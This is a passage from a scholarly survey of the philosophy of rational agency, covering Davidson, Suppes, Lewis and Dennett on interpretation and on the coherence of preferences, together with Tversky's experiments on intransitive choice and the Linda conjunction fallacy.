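The law and the test together imply that we will never find three rods where the first sticks out past the second, the second past the third, and the third past the first. If we seemed to find such rods, we could drop the law, but then we would have no use for the concept of length. We could drop the test, but then it would be unclear what we had meant by "longer". Or we could say that the rods are not rigid and changed as we moved them. Davidson denied that we are forced to accept one of these answers. He held that the laws of measurement taken together are partly *constitutive* of the idea of a system of rigid physical objects.

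For preferences, transitivity is the law and choice is the test. When a man chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, we could say that preferences need not be transitive, that one of his choices was a slip, or that he changed his mind along the way, much as the rods might have stretched. Davidson did not think anyone could clearly say what should convince us that a man had all three preferences at once. He said this was because we can make sense of a preference only against a background of coherent attitudes.

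Davidson admitted that intransitive preferences are a less extreme case than intransitive lengths. It is easy to describe Mr. S. and his reasons, but nobody can describe three rods in a cycle, each longer than the next. A failure of measurement also need not mean that there is nothing to measure. A rubber band, for example, has no fixed length but still takes up space. By itself, the analogy supports only the claim that *numerical* utilities require transitive preferences, which von Neumann and Morgenstern had already built into their axioms. The claim that incoherent creatures have no beliefs or desires at all needs a further argument about how attitudes get their content.

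### Why a belief needs company

In "Mental Events" (1970), Davidson asks what it is for a man to believe that there is life on Mars. If the man produces the sound "Yes" when he hears "Is there life on Mars?", this shows that he has the belief only if he understands English, answers on purpose and takes the sounds as a question. Each of these conditions involves another mental state, and however many we add, we will need more. Davidson calls this the holism of the mental.

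A later example is the belief that it is about to rain. A man who believes this and wants to stay dry should have some tendency to take precautions, such as carrying an umbrella. If he also believes that whenever it rains it pours, he should expect it to pour. We could hardly say that someone who showed none of these connections believed it was about to rain. Davidson's argument, which he spread over several papers, runs roughly as follows.

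1. A belief or desire is the one it is partly because of how it relates to the agent's other attitudes, to her actions and to things in the world.
2. Many of these relations are rational ones, such as the relation between expecting rain, wanting to stay dry and taking an umbrella.
3. An attitude cannot lose these relations in general and remain the same attitude.
4. So a creature has attitudes only if they are, for the most part, rationally related to one another and to what it does.
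5. To be irrational is to depart from that pattern, so only a largely rational creature can be irrational.

Davidson applied the same reasoning to language. Whether a speaker holds a sentence true depends on what she believes and on what her words mean, just as her choice between gambles depends on both her credences and her utilities. An interpreter who knows neither her beliefs nor what her words mean has to work them out together. Davidson proposed that the interpreter start by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, by the interpreter's own standards, and then make room for error and disagreement. He argued that this assumption, which philosophers call charity, is unavoidable, because without it we could not meaningfully accuse anyone of a mistake.

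Much of this concerns what an interpreter can do, but a person whom nobody can interpret might still have thoughts. (Lewis and Dennett, who developed their own accounts of interpretation from 1971 on, faced the same difficulty.) The first premise is supposed to rule out that possibility. If a belief gets its content from its place in a pattern, then someone whose attitudes form no pattern has no hidden beliefs for an interpreter to miss, because nothing would make any of those attitudes a belief about rain rather than about something else.

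The third premise is easier to resist. Davidson himself held that causal relations to things in the world help to fix what a belief is about. If those relations were the main factor, so that a belief was about rain mainly because rain tends to cause it, people could keep their beliefs while reasoning very badly with them. Even if all five premises are true, they require only a good deal of rationality, not transitivity in particular, let alone the independence axiom that Allais's subjects violate.

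### Irrational by one's own standards

In "Incoherence and Irrationality", first published in 1985 and reprinted in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson (2004) returns to Mr. S.'s predicament. He imagines a tenant choosing among three houses, a large one at $1,000 a month, a medium one at $800 and a small one at $600. The tenant prefers large to medium and medium to small, because each step up in size costs fairly little, but prefers small to large, because that difference in rent is too big. Davidson tells him that this is irrational, because whichever house he takes, he will like another better. The tenant answers that he would take the large house if all three were available, and that he prefers the small one to the large one only when no other house is on offer.

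Davidson found this hard to refute. He could complain that a third option should not change how someone ranks the first two, but would have trouble explaining why. He could threaten the tenant with a series of bets that guaranteed a loss, but he now thought this argument needed "plenty of questionable assumptions". Thirty years earlier, he and his co-authors had presented the money pump as making the point obvious.

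Davidson decided that his mistake had been trying to make the tenant *accept* the principles of decision theory. In his view, everyone who has attitudes already subscribes to them, so a person who violates them violates his own principles. He admits that "subscribe" is misleading, since nobody gets to choose these principles and an agent must already be largely rational to decide anything.

Davidson could therefore call someone irrational without simply imposing his own values on them. He described, for example, walking into a neighbour's house in Princeton and taking it for his own. When the neighbour's wife offered him a drink, he thought this was kind of her. He noticed that the furniture had moved and that much of it was new, and put this down to his wife. He realised where he was only when he saw that the room was a mirror image of his own. He thought he had been irrational because he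 kept inventing stranger explanations when, by his own standards, he should have considered a simpler one, not because any single belief was irrational by itself.

Davidson thought that a person may believe something and also believe its negation, provided that he doesn't put the two together. To explain how both beliefs can be active at once, Davidson suggested that the mind is partly divided into compartments. But he held that no one can believe an obvious contradiction while seeing it as one, and that an interpreter who attributes such a belief has made a mistake. He did not settle how far a person can depart from rationality. He said that there is no list of basic principles of rationality, and that the more flamboyant the irrationality we ascribe to someone, the less clear it becomes how to describe *any* of his attitudes. This position is the approximate version of the constitutive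 thesis, and it doesn't specify how close to coherence an agent has to come.

### Suppes's reply

Davidson also uses the argument in *Mental Events*, where he claims that mental events cause physical ones, that causes and effects fall under strict laws, and that no strict laws cover mental events described as mental. He reconciles the three claims by holding that every mental event that interacts with the physical world is also a physical event, and falls under a strict law only when described in physical terms. He argues that no strict law can link beliefs to brain states, because we attribute beliefs by asking what it would be rational for the person to think, and physicists don't use any such standard to describe brains.

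Suppes (1985), in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, replied that Davidson was comparing psychology with a kind of physics now found only in undergraduate teaching. Modern physics is statistical at the fundamental level, and physicists often study systems that are open to outside influences. Measurement also disturbs quantum systems, so psychologists are not alone in affecting what they study when their questions alter their subjects' choices.

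Suppes also thought that psychologists had found serious statistical laws of their own. One of his examples is a model of how children learn a mathematical concept. Until a child has learned it, she answers correctly with probability *p*. On each trial she has a probability *c* of learning it, and after that she always answers correctly. Her probability of a correct answer on trial *n* is therefore

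1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>

If *p* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.2, this comes to 0.5 on the first trial, 0.6 on the second and about 0.93 on the tenth. The experimenters never showed a child the same display twice, so she could not succeed by memorising responses to particular pictures.

Davidson had already answered part of this in a reply to the philosopher Richard Peters, published with the 1971 lecture. He said he had not meant to deny that psychology is a science, and he described much work on perception as far more precise than meteorology or geology. His claim was that psychologists could not refine their generalisations without limit while still describing people in terms of beliefs and desires. Suppes's learning curve is not a counterexample to that claim, nor does it bear on the argument about content. It predicts how often a child will answer correctly, but the experimenter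 must already assume that the child understood the question.

Suppes's remarks about preference are more damaging. Davidson had argued that when a man takes an apple instead of a pear, he might be choosing what is on his left, or what is red. Repeating the test helps only if we know what the man counts as the same choice, and Davidson thought that settling this requires a theory of what his words mean. Suppes answered that this is a standard problem of experimental design. A physicist who thinks that a certain force is moving the particles in a cloud chamber also has to rule out other causes. Psychologists can do the same when they test which sugar solution an animal prefers, even though the animal can't speak.

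Suppes also objected to Davidson's claim that creatures without language have no beliefs. Davidson had argued that a believer must have the concept of belief, and so must understand that beliefs can be mistaken. Suppes pointed out that children act on what they take to be feasible well before they talk, and that at around 22 months, when they speak in single words, they can hardly have a general concept of truth.

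These are good reasons to separate having preferences from having a language, but they leave the link between preferences and coherence mostly intact. If an animal's choices between two solutions followed no pattern, the experimenter could not say which it preferred. Suppes's own examples also depend on behavior fitting the attitudes we attribute. We say that a cat meowing at the door thinks it is time to be fed because that belief, together with a desire for food, would make sense of the meowing.

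### Fourteen changes of mind

Because Mr. S. makes his trades one after another, someone could say that his ranking was coherent at every moment and that he changed his mind between trades. The same defence is available for any observable cycle of choices. But if no observation could count against transitivity, the claim that agents have transitive preferences looks more like a decision about how to describe agents than a truth about them.

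Davidson and colleagues raised this problem in 1955. If a preference is nothing more than a particular choice, they said, we can never prove how someone ranks more than two options. They suggested that preferences are dispositions that last for some time, and that choices are only evidence for them. Mr. S.'s choices are then evidence that his ranking is irrational, and we would reconsider if we learned that he had changed his mind about the first and last posts. They were less careful elsewhere in the paper, where they defended transitivity against cases where people's valuations change by saying that an option at a later time is a different option. Redescribing options this way would get rid of every cycle.

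If preferences are lasting dispositions, explaining the trades by changes of mind becomes less believable the longer the trading goes on. Suppose Mr. S. goes round the circle ten times, making thirty trades and losing $750. A coherent ranking can account for two trades in a row but never for three, because any three consecutive trades make up the whole cycle. He would therefore need at least fifteen successive rankings, which means changing his mind at least fourteen times, each time just before the department head's next offer. This is always possible, but it is far more plausible that he has had the same circular preferences all along.

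Davidson later answered differently, holding that the more basic a norm is, the less it is an empirical question whether an agent conforms to it. He would therefore not have expected any single series of choices to refute transitivity. But the interpretation as a whole can still fail. If we can find no coherent and plausible pattern in someone's attitudes and actions, Davidson says, we give up the chance of treating them as a person. On this view, the interpreter decides whether to treat Mr. S.'s last trade as a slip, a change of mind or a real inconsistency, and she should choose whichever makes best sense of everything else he says and does.

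That answer allows her to conclude that his preferences really are circular. In 1971 Davidson had doubted that anyone could say what would convince us of this. The 1985 tenant comes close to providing such evidence, because he states all three preferences in a single conversation and shows no sign of changing his mind. Davidson allows that a person can violate the principles of decision theory in this way, provided that he is largely rational in the rest of what he thinks and does.

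## Lewis and Dennett on interpretation by best fit, from 1971

Davidson's interpreter knows which sentences a speaker holds true and has to find out what they mean. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) started without that knowledge. He imagined a man called Karl about whom we know every physical fact, including how he moves and what light and sound reach him, and from these facts we have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Daniel Dennett had begun in 1971 with the more practical question of when it is worth treating something as having beliefs at all. Both men answered that a thing has the beliefs and desires that fit it best, but they disagreed about what has to fit.

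### Karl and the physical facts

Lewis used an imaginary all-knowing interpreter to ask what makes it true that Karl believes one thing rather than another. He did not suppose that anyone could carry out the interpreter's task. He assumed that the physical facts settle the question as far as anything does.

Lewis thought we get from the physical facts to the mental ones through the common-sense theory of persons we all use. He drew six principles from it, four of which concern Karl's language. The other two, Charity and Rationalization, connect Karl's attitudes with his evidence and behaviour.

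Charity requires us to attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires that we think he ought to have, allowing for the life he has led. If his evidence was misleading, we should take him to believe roughly what we would have believed on the same evidence. His upbringing may also have given him tastes that we lack, such as a liking for raw eel.

Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up, then, given the attitudes we attribute to him, no other behaviour open to him at that moment may have a higher expected utility. "Behaviour" here means bare movement. The data include the path that Karl's fingers took but not the fact that he signed a cheque, because signing a cheque involves an intention. The principle applies only if Karl's attitudes are coherent enough for us to compare the expected utilities of his options.

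Lewis preferred to work out Karl's attitudes first, treating his speech like any other movement, and then to find the meanings of his words. Davidson's method gives language a much larger role. Lewis's order allows for creatures that have beliefs and desires but no language, such as young children and cats, in Suppes's view.

### Decision theory as common sense

Lewis thought that decision theory, "if we omit the frills", organised platitudes about belief, desire and choice that everyone already accepts. This is a reply to the objection that if our concepts of belief and desire come from common sense, it is odd to define them with a mathematical theory that few people have heard of. Lewis agreed that scientific discoveries had no place in the definition, because including them would change the subject, but he denied that decision theory was such a discovery.

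In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott compares this knowledge to a speaker's grasp of grammar, which lets people follow rules they could not state. He quotes a letter in which Lewis says that ordinary people need only be able to recognise the principles, once explained, as something they had believed all along. The link between expecting rain and taking an umbrella would easily pass this test, but the independence axiom might not, given how people respond to Allais's choices. Thoma has criticised Lewis's appeal to platitudes.

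On Lewis's account, something counts as Karl's system of beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it "more or less conforms" to the common-sense principles. This is the approximate version of the constitutive thesis. On this version, the claim that nearly every human being has such a system is empirical, though very safe. In 1994 Lewis warned against concluding that anyone with beliefs must be an ideally rational *homo economicus*, and said that common sense requires only "near-enough rationality". He thought the exact theory described standards people would like to live up to. Meeting them would take enormous memory and calculation, so people use shortcuts.

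### The defective calculator

In the 1974 paper, Karl's attitudes had to make sense of Karl's own behaviour. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, decided that this was too individualistic. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When its hardware is in a certain state, the number 6099241494 is in register 17. Suppose that one 58C has a manufacturing fault, so that this state no longer has its usual effects. If we looked only at this machine, we would have no reason to think that the state stored that number. Lewis held that it still does, because of the state's role in 58Cs generally.

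He said the same about people. The belief that one is a fool is whichever inner state typically has the causes and effects of that belief in human beings. Karl can be in that state, and so believe he is a fool, even if it has quite different effects in him. The interpreter therefore has to find the scheme that works best for Karl's kind as a whole, and then use it to work out Karl's attitudes from his inner states.

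The demand for coherence now applies to the kind rather than the individual. Most human beings must be roughly rational, but any one of them may deviate widely. What Karl believes therefore depends partly on how other people's brains work. Lewis admitted that this was awkward, since we tend to think of Karl's mental states as intrinsic to him, but he saw no way to respect that intuition fully while also allowing for defective cases. He also conceded that it may be unclear which kind Karl belongs to. If human brains differed enough from one another, Karl's kind might contain only him and the people he might have been, and his own rationality would matter again.

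The calculator example covers only some forms of irrationality. The faulty machine stores an ordinary number and mishandles it. In a simplified model that Lewis used in 1983, every inner state likewise gets credences that obey the probability laws, along with utilities. A deviant person in this model has coherent attitudes but acts on them badly, like the woman who leaves her umbrella at home. No state in the model could give Mr. S. his circular preferences among the three posts. To describe him, Lewis would need the looser theory that the model was meant to approximate. Lewis also discussed the possibility that one person's attitudes are fragmented, which is similar to Davidson's suggestion about compartments.

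### What the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem delivers

Lewis referred his readers to Richard Jeffrey for the details of expected utility. In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions, including those about her own acts, by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is if the proposition is true.

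Ethan Bolker's theorem assumes that this ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. If two propositions cannot both be true and she prefers one to the other, the news that one or the other is true must rank between them. Another axiom ensures that a test for whether she finds two propositions equally probable gives the same result whichever third proposition we use in it. The theorem also assumes that she can always divide a proposition into more specific ones. If her preferences meet these conditions, there are utilities, and credences that obey the probability laws, on which she ranks every proposition by its expected utility.

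However, more than one set of credences will do. In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who considers two pieces of good news. The first is that it will snow in London next December and she will have a successful career. The second is the same, but with snow in Copenhagen. Suppose she would prefer the London news, and that we assign a value of 0 to anything she already knows for certain. The following two interpretations are then equally good.

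| | First interpretation: credence × utility | Second interpretation: credence × utility |
|---|---|---|
| Snow in London and a successful career | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 |
| Snow in Copenhagen and a successful career | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |

Karla thinks the Copenhagen news more likely on the first interpretation and the London news more likely on the second. Schwarz (2012) gives the general formula in *Representation theorems and the indeterminacy of mental content*. Apart from the choice of unit, we multiply each credence by 1 + *ku* and divide each utility by the same amount, where *u* is the utility of the proposition and *k* is a constant, here 0.5. Doing this for every proposition leaves Karla's preferences unchanged, so they fix the products in the table but not the individual credences and utilities. The problem disappears if her utilities are unbounded, but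 Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people's utilities are, and see no reason why having beliefs should depend on having unbounded utilities.

### Green emeralds and blue ones

Lewis gave a different argument for underdetermination in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983). He supposed that the interpreter knows all of Karl's evidence and behaviour, and how Karl would have behaved given different evidence. In *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, Elliott (2021) reconstructs the argument with three possible worlds in which Karl senses and does exactly the same things.

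| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Expected utility of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interpretation | credence 0.1, utility 3 | credence 0.2, utility 6 | credence 0.3, utility 9 | (0.3 + 1.2 + 2.7) / 0.6 = 7 |
| Twisted interpretation | credence 0.3, utility 7 | credence 0.3, utility 7 | credence 0, utility 5 | (2.1 + 2.1 + 0) / 0.6 = 7 |

Both interpretations give the three worlds together a credence of 0.6 and an expected utility of 7. Karl's options and evidence never distinguish between them, so both interpretations predict the same behaviour whatever he learns. But on the ordinary interpretation he thinks World 3 is the most likely of the three, while on the twisted one he is certain that it is not actual.

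Schwarz gives a more vivid example. Suppose that nothing Karl does or senses depends on the colour of unobserved emeralds. We can take each group of worlds that are alike in what he does and senses, move all his credence in that group to one of its worlds where the unobserved emeralds are blue, and give that world the group's average utility. The resulting interpretation fits his behaviour perfectly, and it represents him as certain that unobserved emeralds are blue. We could use the same method to interpret him as certain that they are red.

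Lewis concluded that we need limits on what people can reasonably believe and want, and called the contents that respect these limits *eligible*. He said that a basic craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible, and so would a basic desire to live long unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. These limits mainly break ties between interpretations that otherwise fit equally well.

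In 1974 Lewis had already said that a proof that two very different interpretations of Karl could both satisfy every constraint perfectly would only show that we had not found all the constraints. He did accept some indeterminacy where no interpretation fits perfectly, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. So no proof of underdetermination could count against his theory, and it matters a lot whether someone can state the missing constraints. Elliott, who thinks Lewis was basically right, notes that Lewis said little about them and gave little argument that they would be enough.

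The argument also limits the role of coherence in a theory of agency. Karl's attitudes are just as coherent on the twisted interpretation as on the ordinary one. To rule out the twisted one, we have to assume that he is sensible as well as coherent.

### Why the theorems do not close the gap

Elliott argues that Savage's theorem, which seems to show that choices determine credences, does not really conflict with Lewis. Elliott's reason is that the theorem starts from a ranking of all the agent's options, which the facts about what Karl does never supply. Suppose Karl goes out for Thai food when he could also have gone out for Italian, danced around like a chicken or sung a Springsteen ballad. His choice shows that he preferred none of these to the Thai food, but not whether he would rather dance or sing. Giving him different evidence is unlikely to help. Sights and sounds might change his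 mind about dinner, but he will not learn from them that his only options are to dance or sing.

Economists usually deal with this by asking what Karl would choose if dancing and singing were his only options. Elliott replies that Karl would have to notice the change. If his beliefs stayed the same, nothing would explain why he no longer went out for Thai food. If he came to believe he could only dance or sing, his view of the world would have changed so much that we could learn little about his actual preferences from his choice. Elliott allows that the method works for small restrictions, presumably such as a restaurant running out of one dish. An experimenter can also describe two options and ask her subject to choose, but she relies on knowing what the words mean to him, which Karl's interpreter does not know.

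### A trilemma for Karla's interpreter

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, and ask whether an interpreter could use any of the main theorems to find it from physical facts alone. They argue that each theorem leaves the interpreter with several conflicting answers, does not apply to ordinary agents, or needs information the interpreter cannot have.

Jeffrey's theory gives conflicting answers, so if Karla thinks snow in Copenhagen more likely, the interpreter cannot discover it. This creates a further difficulty for Davidson, who hoped to use the theory to find out which sentences a speaker holds true. If a sentence has a credence of 0.6 on one interpretation and 0.4 on another, the interpreter cannot tell whether Karla holds it true, and so lacks the data he needs to work out what her words mean.

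Savage's theory yields a single set of credences but demands too much of Karla. For every consequence, she must have preferences about an act that would have that consequence whatever happened. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu have shown that two such acts are enough, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that even two are too many. If Karla believed that a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she would still have to rank an act that had the same consequence whether the meteorite struck or humanity survived for another 200,000 years. No such act is possible, and she would probably know this. It would be absurd to say that she has no beliefs because she has no preference about such an act. Her lack of a preference would not make her incoherent in any ordinary sense either, so this is an objection to Savage's assumptions about the range of her preferences rather than to transitivity.

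Other theorists add to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce adds a ranking of propositions by how confident Karla is in them. This fixes her credences uniquely, but her confidence is what the interpreter was trying to find out. Richard Bradley adds preferences about conditionals. For example, Karla might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but no choice of meals would reveal how she ranks the two conditionals.

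Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make a convincing case that no existing theorem leads from Karla's physical behaviour to her beliefs. They do not claim to rule out every possible theory, but they think it foolhardy to hope for a better one. Elliott objects that Lewis never planned to work out preferences first and derive everything else from them. On his reading, Lewis defined beliefs, desires and experiences together, by their typical causes and effects. For example, a state is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round if, and only if, round things usually cause it and it leads to the beliefs and behaviour we would expect from someone who had seen something round.

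This answers one of Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's points, that the interpreter cannot apply Charity without first knowing Karla's evidence and how she weighs it. If we define all these states together, the interpreter does not need to know any of them first. But Lewis's theory then depends heavily on the limits on reasonable belief and desire, which he only sketched.

### Dennett's intentional stance

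Dennett's example in 1971 was a computer that plays chess. We could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the *physical stance*) or from the way its program works (the *design stance*), but for a good program both take far too much work. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position on the board, and to look for its best move. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. We work out what something ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purposes, then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

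In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett claimed that there is nothing more to being a believer than being something whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way. To keep the claim from covering everything, he added that attributing beliefs and desires must let us predict something we could not have predicted otherwise. If we say that a lectern wants to be at the centre of the room and believes that it is already there, we correctly predict that it will not move, but the lectern does not count as a believer because we could have predicted this anyway.

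Lewis called himself "a robust realist about beliefs and desires". He meant that they are inner states that cause behaviour, and he rejected any theory that replaced them with patterns in what people are disposed to do. Dennett accepted a theory of that kind. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say he thought that we project beliefs onto the physical world, and they set his view aside as anti-realist. But Dennett insisted that the patterns are objective, and that someone who predicted people's movements entirely from physics would miss something real.

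The two views differ over the deviant Karl. Karl is in the state that, in most people, plays the role of believing oneself a fool, so Lewis says that he has that belief. If attributing the belief does not help us predict anything Karl does, Dennett has no reason to say that he has it. They also differ when two interpretations predict someone's behaviour equally well. Dennett accepted that there might then be no fact about which is correct, whereas Lewis would have looked for another constraint.

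Dennett's strategy is to assume at first that the subject is fully rational, and to make allowances when the predictions fail. Stephen Stich objected that this leaves no good way to describe people who reason badly. In practice, the subject needs to be only as rational as successful prediction requires, which may vary from one subject to another.

### A goal for every machine

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step, and suppose a theorist knows how it would respond to any series of inputs. The theorist imagines an environment that reacts to the system's outputs and sometimes emits a signal of success, which the system cannot detect. If no other behaviour would give a higher probability of at least one success in that environment,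 the theorist may describe the system as believing it is in that environment and aiming for success. The imagined environment need not resemble the real one.

Suppose, to adapt their example, that a robot has a 0.9 chance of succeeding on its first step and landing in environment X. Otherwise it fails and lands in Y. Its sensors cannot tell the two apart. Action A would bring a second success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Doing A leaves the robot's chance of at least one success at 0.9, because A helps only where the robot has already succeeded. Doing B raises that chance to 1. The best robot therefore always does B, even though it is probably in X.

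At least two descriptions of the robot's beliefs after the first step fit its behaviour perfectly. In the first, it acts as if it is certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues get this result by updating the robot's beliefs on the assumption that it has not yet succeeded, although the robot has no evidence of that. In the second, it believes to degree 0.9 that it is in X, where it has nothing left to gain. So even this very simple robot has no unique set of beliefs.

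They also prove that for any deterministic system, there is an imagined environment in which its behaviour is better than every alternative. The proof uses an environment in which the slightest departure from what the system actually does would make success impossible. By this standard a thermostat behaves ideally, and so does Mr. S. if his goal is to pay his department head $25 at each step of the circle. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* similarly objects to Lewis that, on one way of applying Charity and Rationalization, anything Karl did would confirm them.

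McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. They suspect the missing part has to do with limits on a system's memory and other resources. Lewis and Dennett could both reject the peculiar goal we gave to Mr. S. Lewis would find it as unintelligible as a craving for mud, and Dennett would find it useless, because we could not state it until we knew every trade Mr. S. would make. A description of how he weighs rank against salary is more helpful, because we could use it to predict how he would respond to an offer from another university, even though it gives him circular preferences.

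## Experiments on incoherent choice and belief, 1969–2011

Mr. S. chooses between two posts by rank when their salaries differ by $500, and by salary when they differ by $1,000. Anyone who chooses this way should produce cycles, and an experimenter who knows the rule should be able to predict where they will occur. The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to make such predictions in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Several researchers, including Davidson and Marschak, had looked for cycles in people's repeated choices and found none that were statistically significant. Tversky thought they were unlikely to find any without a theory of which options to offer.

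### Five gambles

Tversky drew up five gambles, each of which paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed each gamble on a card that showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. People could easily see that $5.00 was more than $4.75, but had trouble telling 7/24 of a disc from 8/24. He expected some of them to ignore the small difference in odds between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize. The difference in odds between a and e is plain, so he expected the same people to choose e for its better odds. Someone who chooses in both these ways prefers a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e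 to a.

To find such people, he gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short preliminary test and kept the eight whose answers showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, and he mixed in other gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of the gambles they had chosen for real money.

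Subject 1 chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Tversky counted someone as preferring whichever option they chose more than half the time. By that standard, six of the eight subjects had circular preferences, which he judged statistically significant for five of them. All the violations ran in the direction he had predicted, whereas random choices would have produced cycles in both directions. Davidson had found that cycles almost vanished when he pooled each person's choices over all the sessions, but Tversky's subjects still showed them after pooling.

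The fourth subject described the rule himself. He said that neighbouring gambles differed only a little, so he took the higher payoff, but that a and e were far apart, so he took the higher probability. Asked whether this might make his choices intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Most subjects said that people are transitive and should be.

The cycles depended on how carefully Tversky designed the options. In a single session with 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, but only six did when he doubled the steps in the odds, and eight when he made the steps in the prizes smaller. In a second experiment, students chose between imaginary college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky first estimated how large a difference in intellect each student would overlook, then made up applicants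 to match. About 31 per cent of the triples were circular. The expected share was 30 per cent under his rule and 20 per cent under the best-fitting transitive model. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake. When he heard the rule, he called it a reasonable way to make choices.

### A sensible rule that goes in circles

Tversky accepted that a person with circular preferences is open to a money pump, but he doubted that his subjects were irrational. It takes a lot of effort to weigh every feature of a job or an applicant against every other. Ignoring small differences saves most of that effort and usually leads to the same choice. This shortcut fails when someone has arranged the options to exploit it, as Tversky had. In his example, a man goes to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each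 costs little compared with the car. He ends up with a $2,593 car and realises he would rather have the simple one than pay $504 for the extras.

A person can also have circular preferences without ignoring any information. Suppose she compares two of the gambles by counting the steps between them in the table. She gives the larger prize one point per step, and the better odds a third of the square of the number of steps. For neighbours, the larger prize gets 1 point and the better odds get 1/3, so she prefers the gamble with the larger prize. For a and e, which are four steps apart, the larger prize gets 4 points and the better odds get 16/3, so she prefers the gamble with the better odds. Her preferences are circular because large differences in odds count more than in proportion to their size. Tversky proved that if options have three or more features, people who compare them one feature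 at a time and add up the differences are sure to have transitive preferences only if every difference counts in strict proportion to its size.

Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also starts from differences that carry disproportionate weight, and concludes that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases. Paul Anand used a similar idea against Davidson's analogy with length. According to Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Anand compared preference with matches between sports teams, where the top team may beat the second but lose to a lower one whose players match up well against it. If choosing is like holding a match, the options need not have any property that corresponds to length. This matters for the constitutive thesis because Davidson's argument requires an agent's attitudes to be *rationally* related. If some cycles are rational,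 his argument gives no reason to exclude them.

### Linda the bank teller

The best-known experiment on incoherent credences is about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second.

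Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. By the probability laws, a person's credence that Linda is a bank teller must equal the sum of her credences that Linda is a feminist bank teller and that Linda is a bank teller but not a feminist. Someone with credence 0.3 in "feminist bank teller" and 0.2 in "bank teller" would need a credence of −0.1 in "bank teller but not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy. They thought people answer by judging how closely Linda resembles the typical member of each group. People are right that she resembles a typical feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller, but resemblance does not obey the probability laws.

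The students might have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried other versions.

| Task | Respondents | Favoured "feminist bank teller" |
|---|---|---|
| Say which statement is more probable | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
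| Say which to bet on for a prize of $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses | 36% |

The drop from 85 to 56 per cent suggests that wording accounts for some of the original answers, but it can hardly account for all of them. Doctors made the same mistake about patients' symptoms in 91 per cent of cases on average, and 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they had understood each symptom as one among several. Another test did not use the word "probable". Students picked a sequence and could win $25 if it appeared anywhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65 per cent picked GRGRRR over RGRRR. The longer sequence looks more like the die because it has more green, but it contains the shorter one, so it cannot appear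 unless the shorter one does too.

Fewer people commit the conjunction fallacy when asked how many women out of a hundred would fit each description. Some psychologists think this is because counting people makes it obvious that one group includes the other. Others think asking for a number of people removes an ambiguity in the word "probability", in which case some of the original answers were not about credence.

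### Cohen, Dennett and Stich

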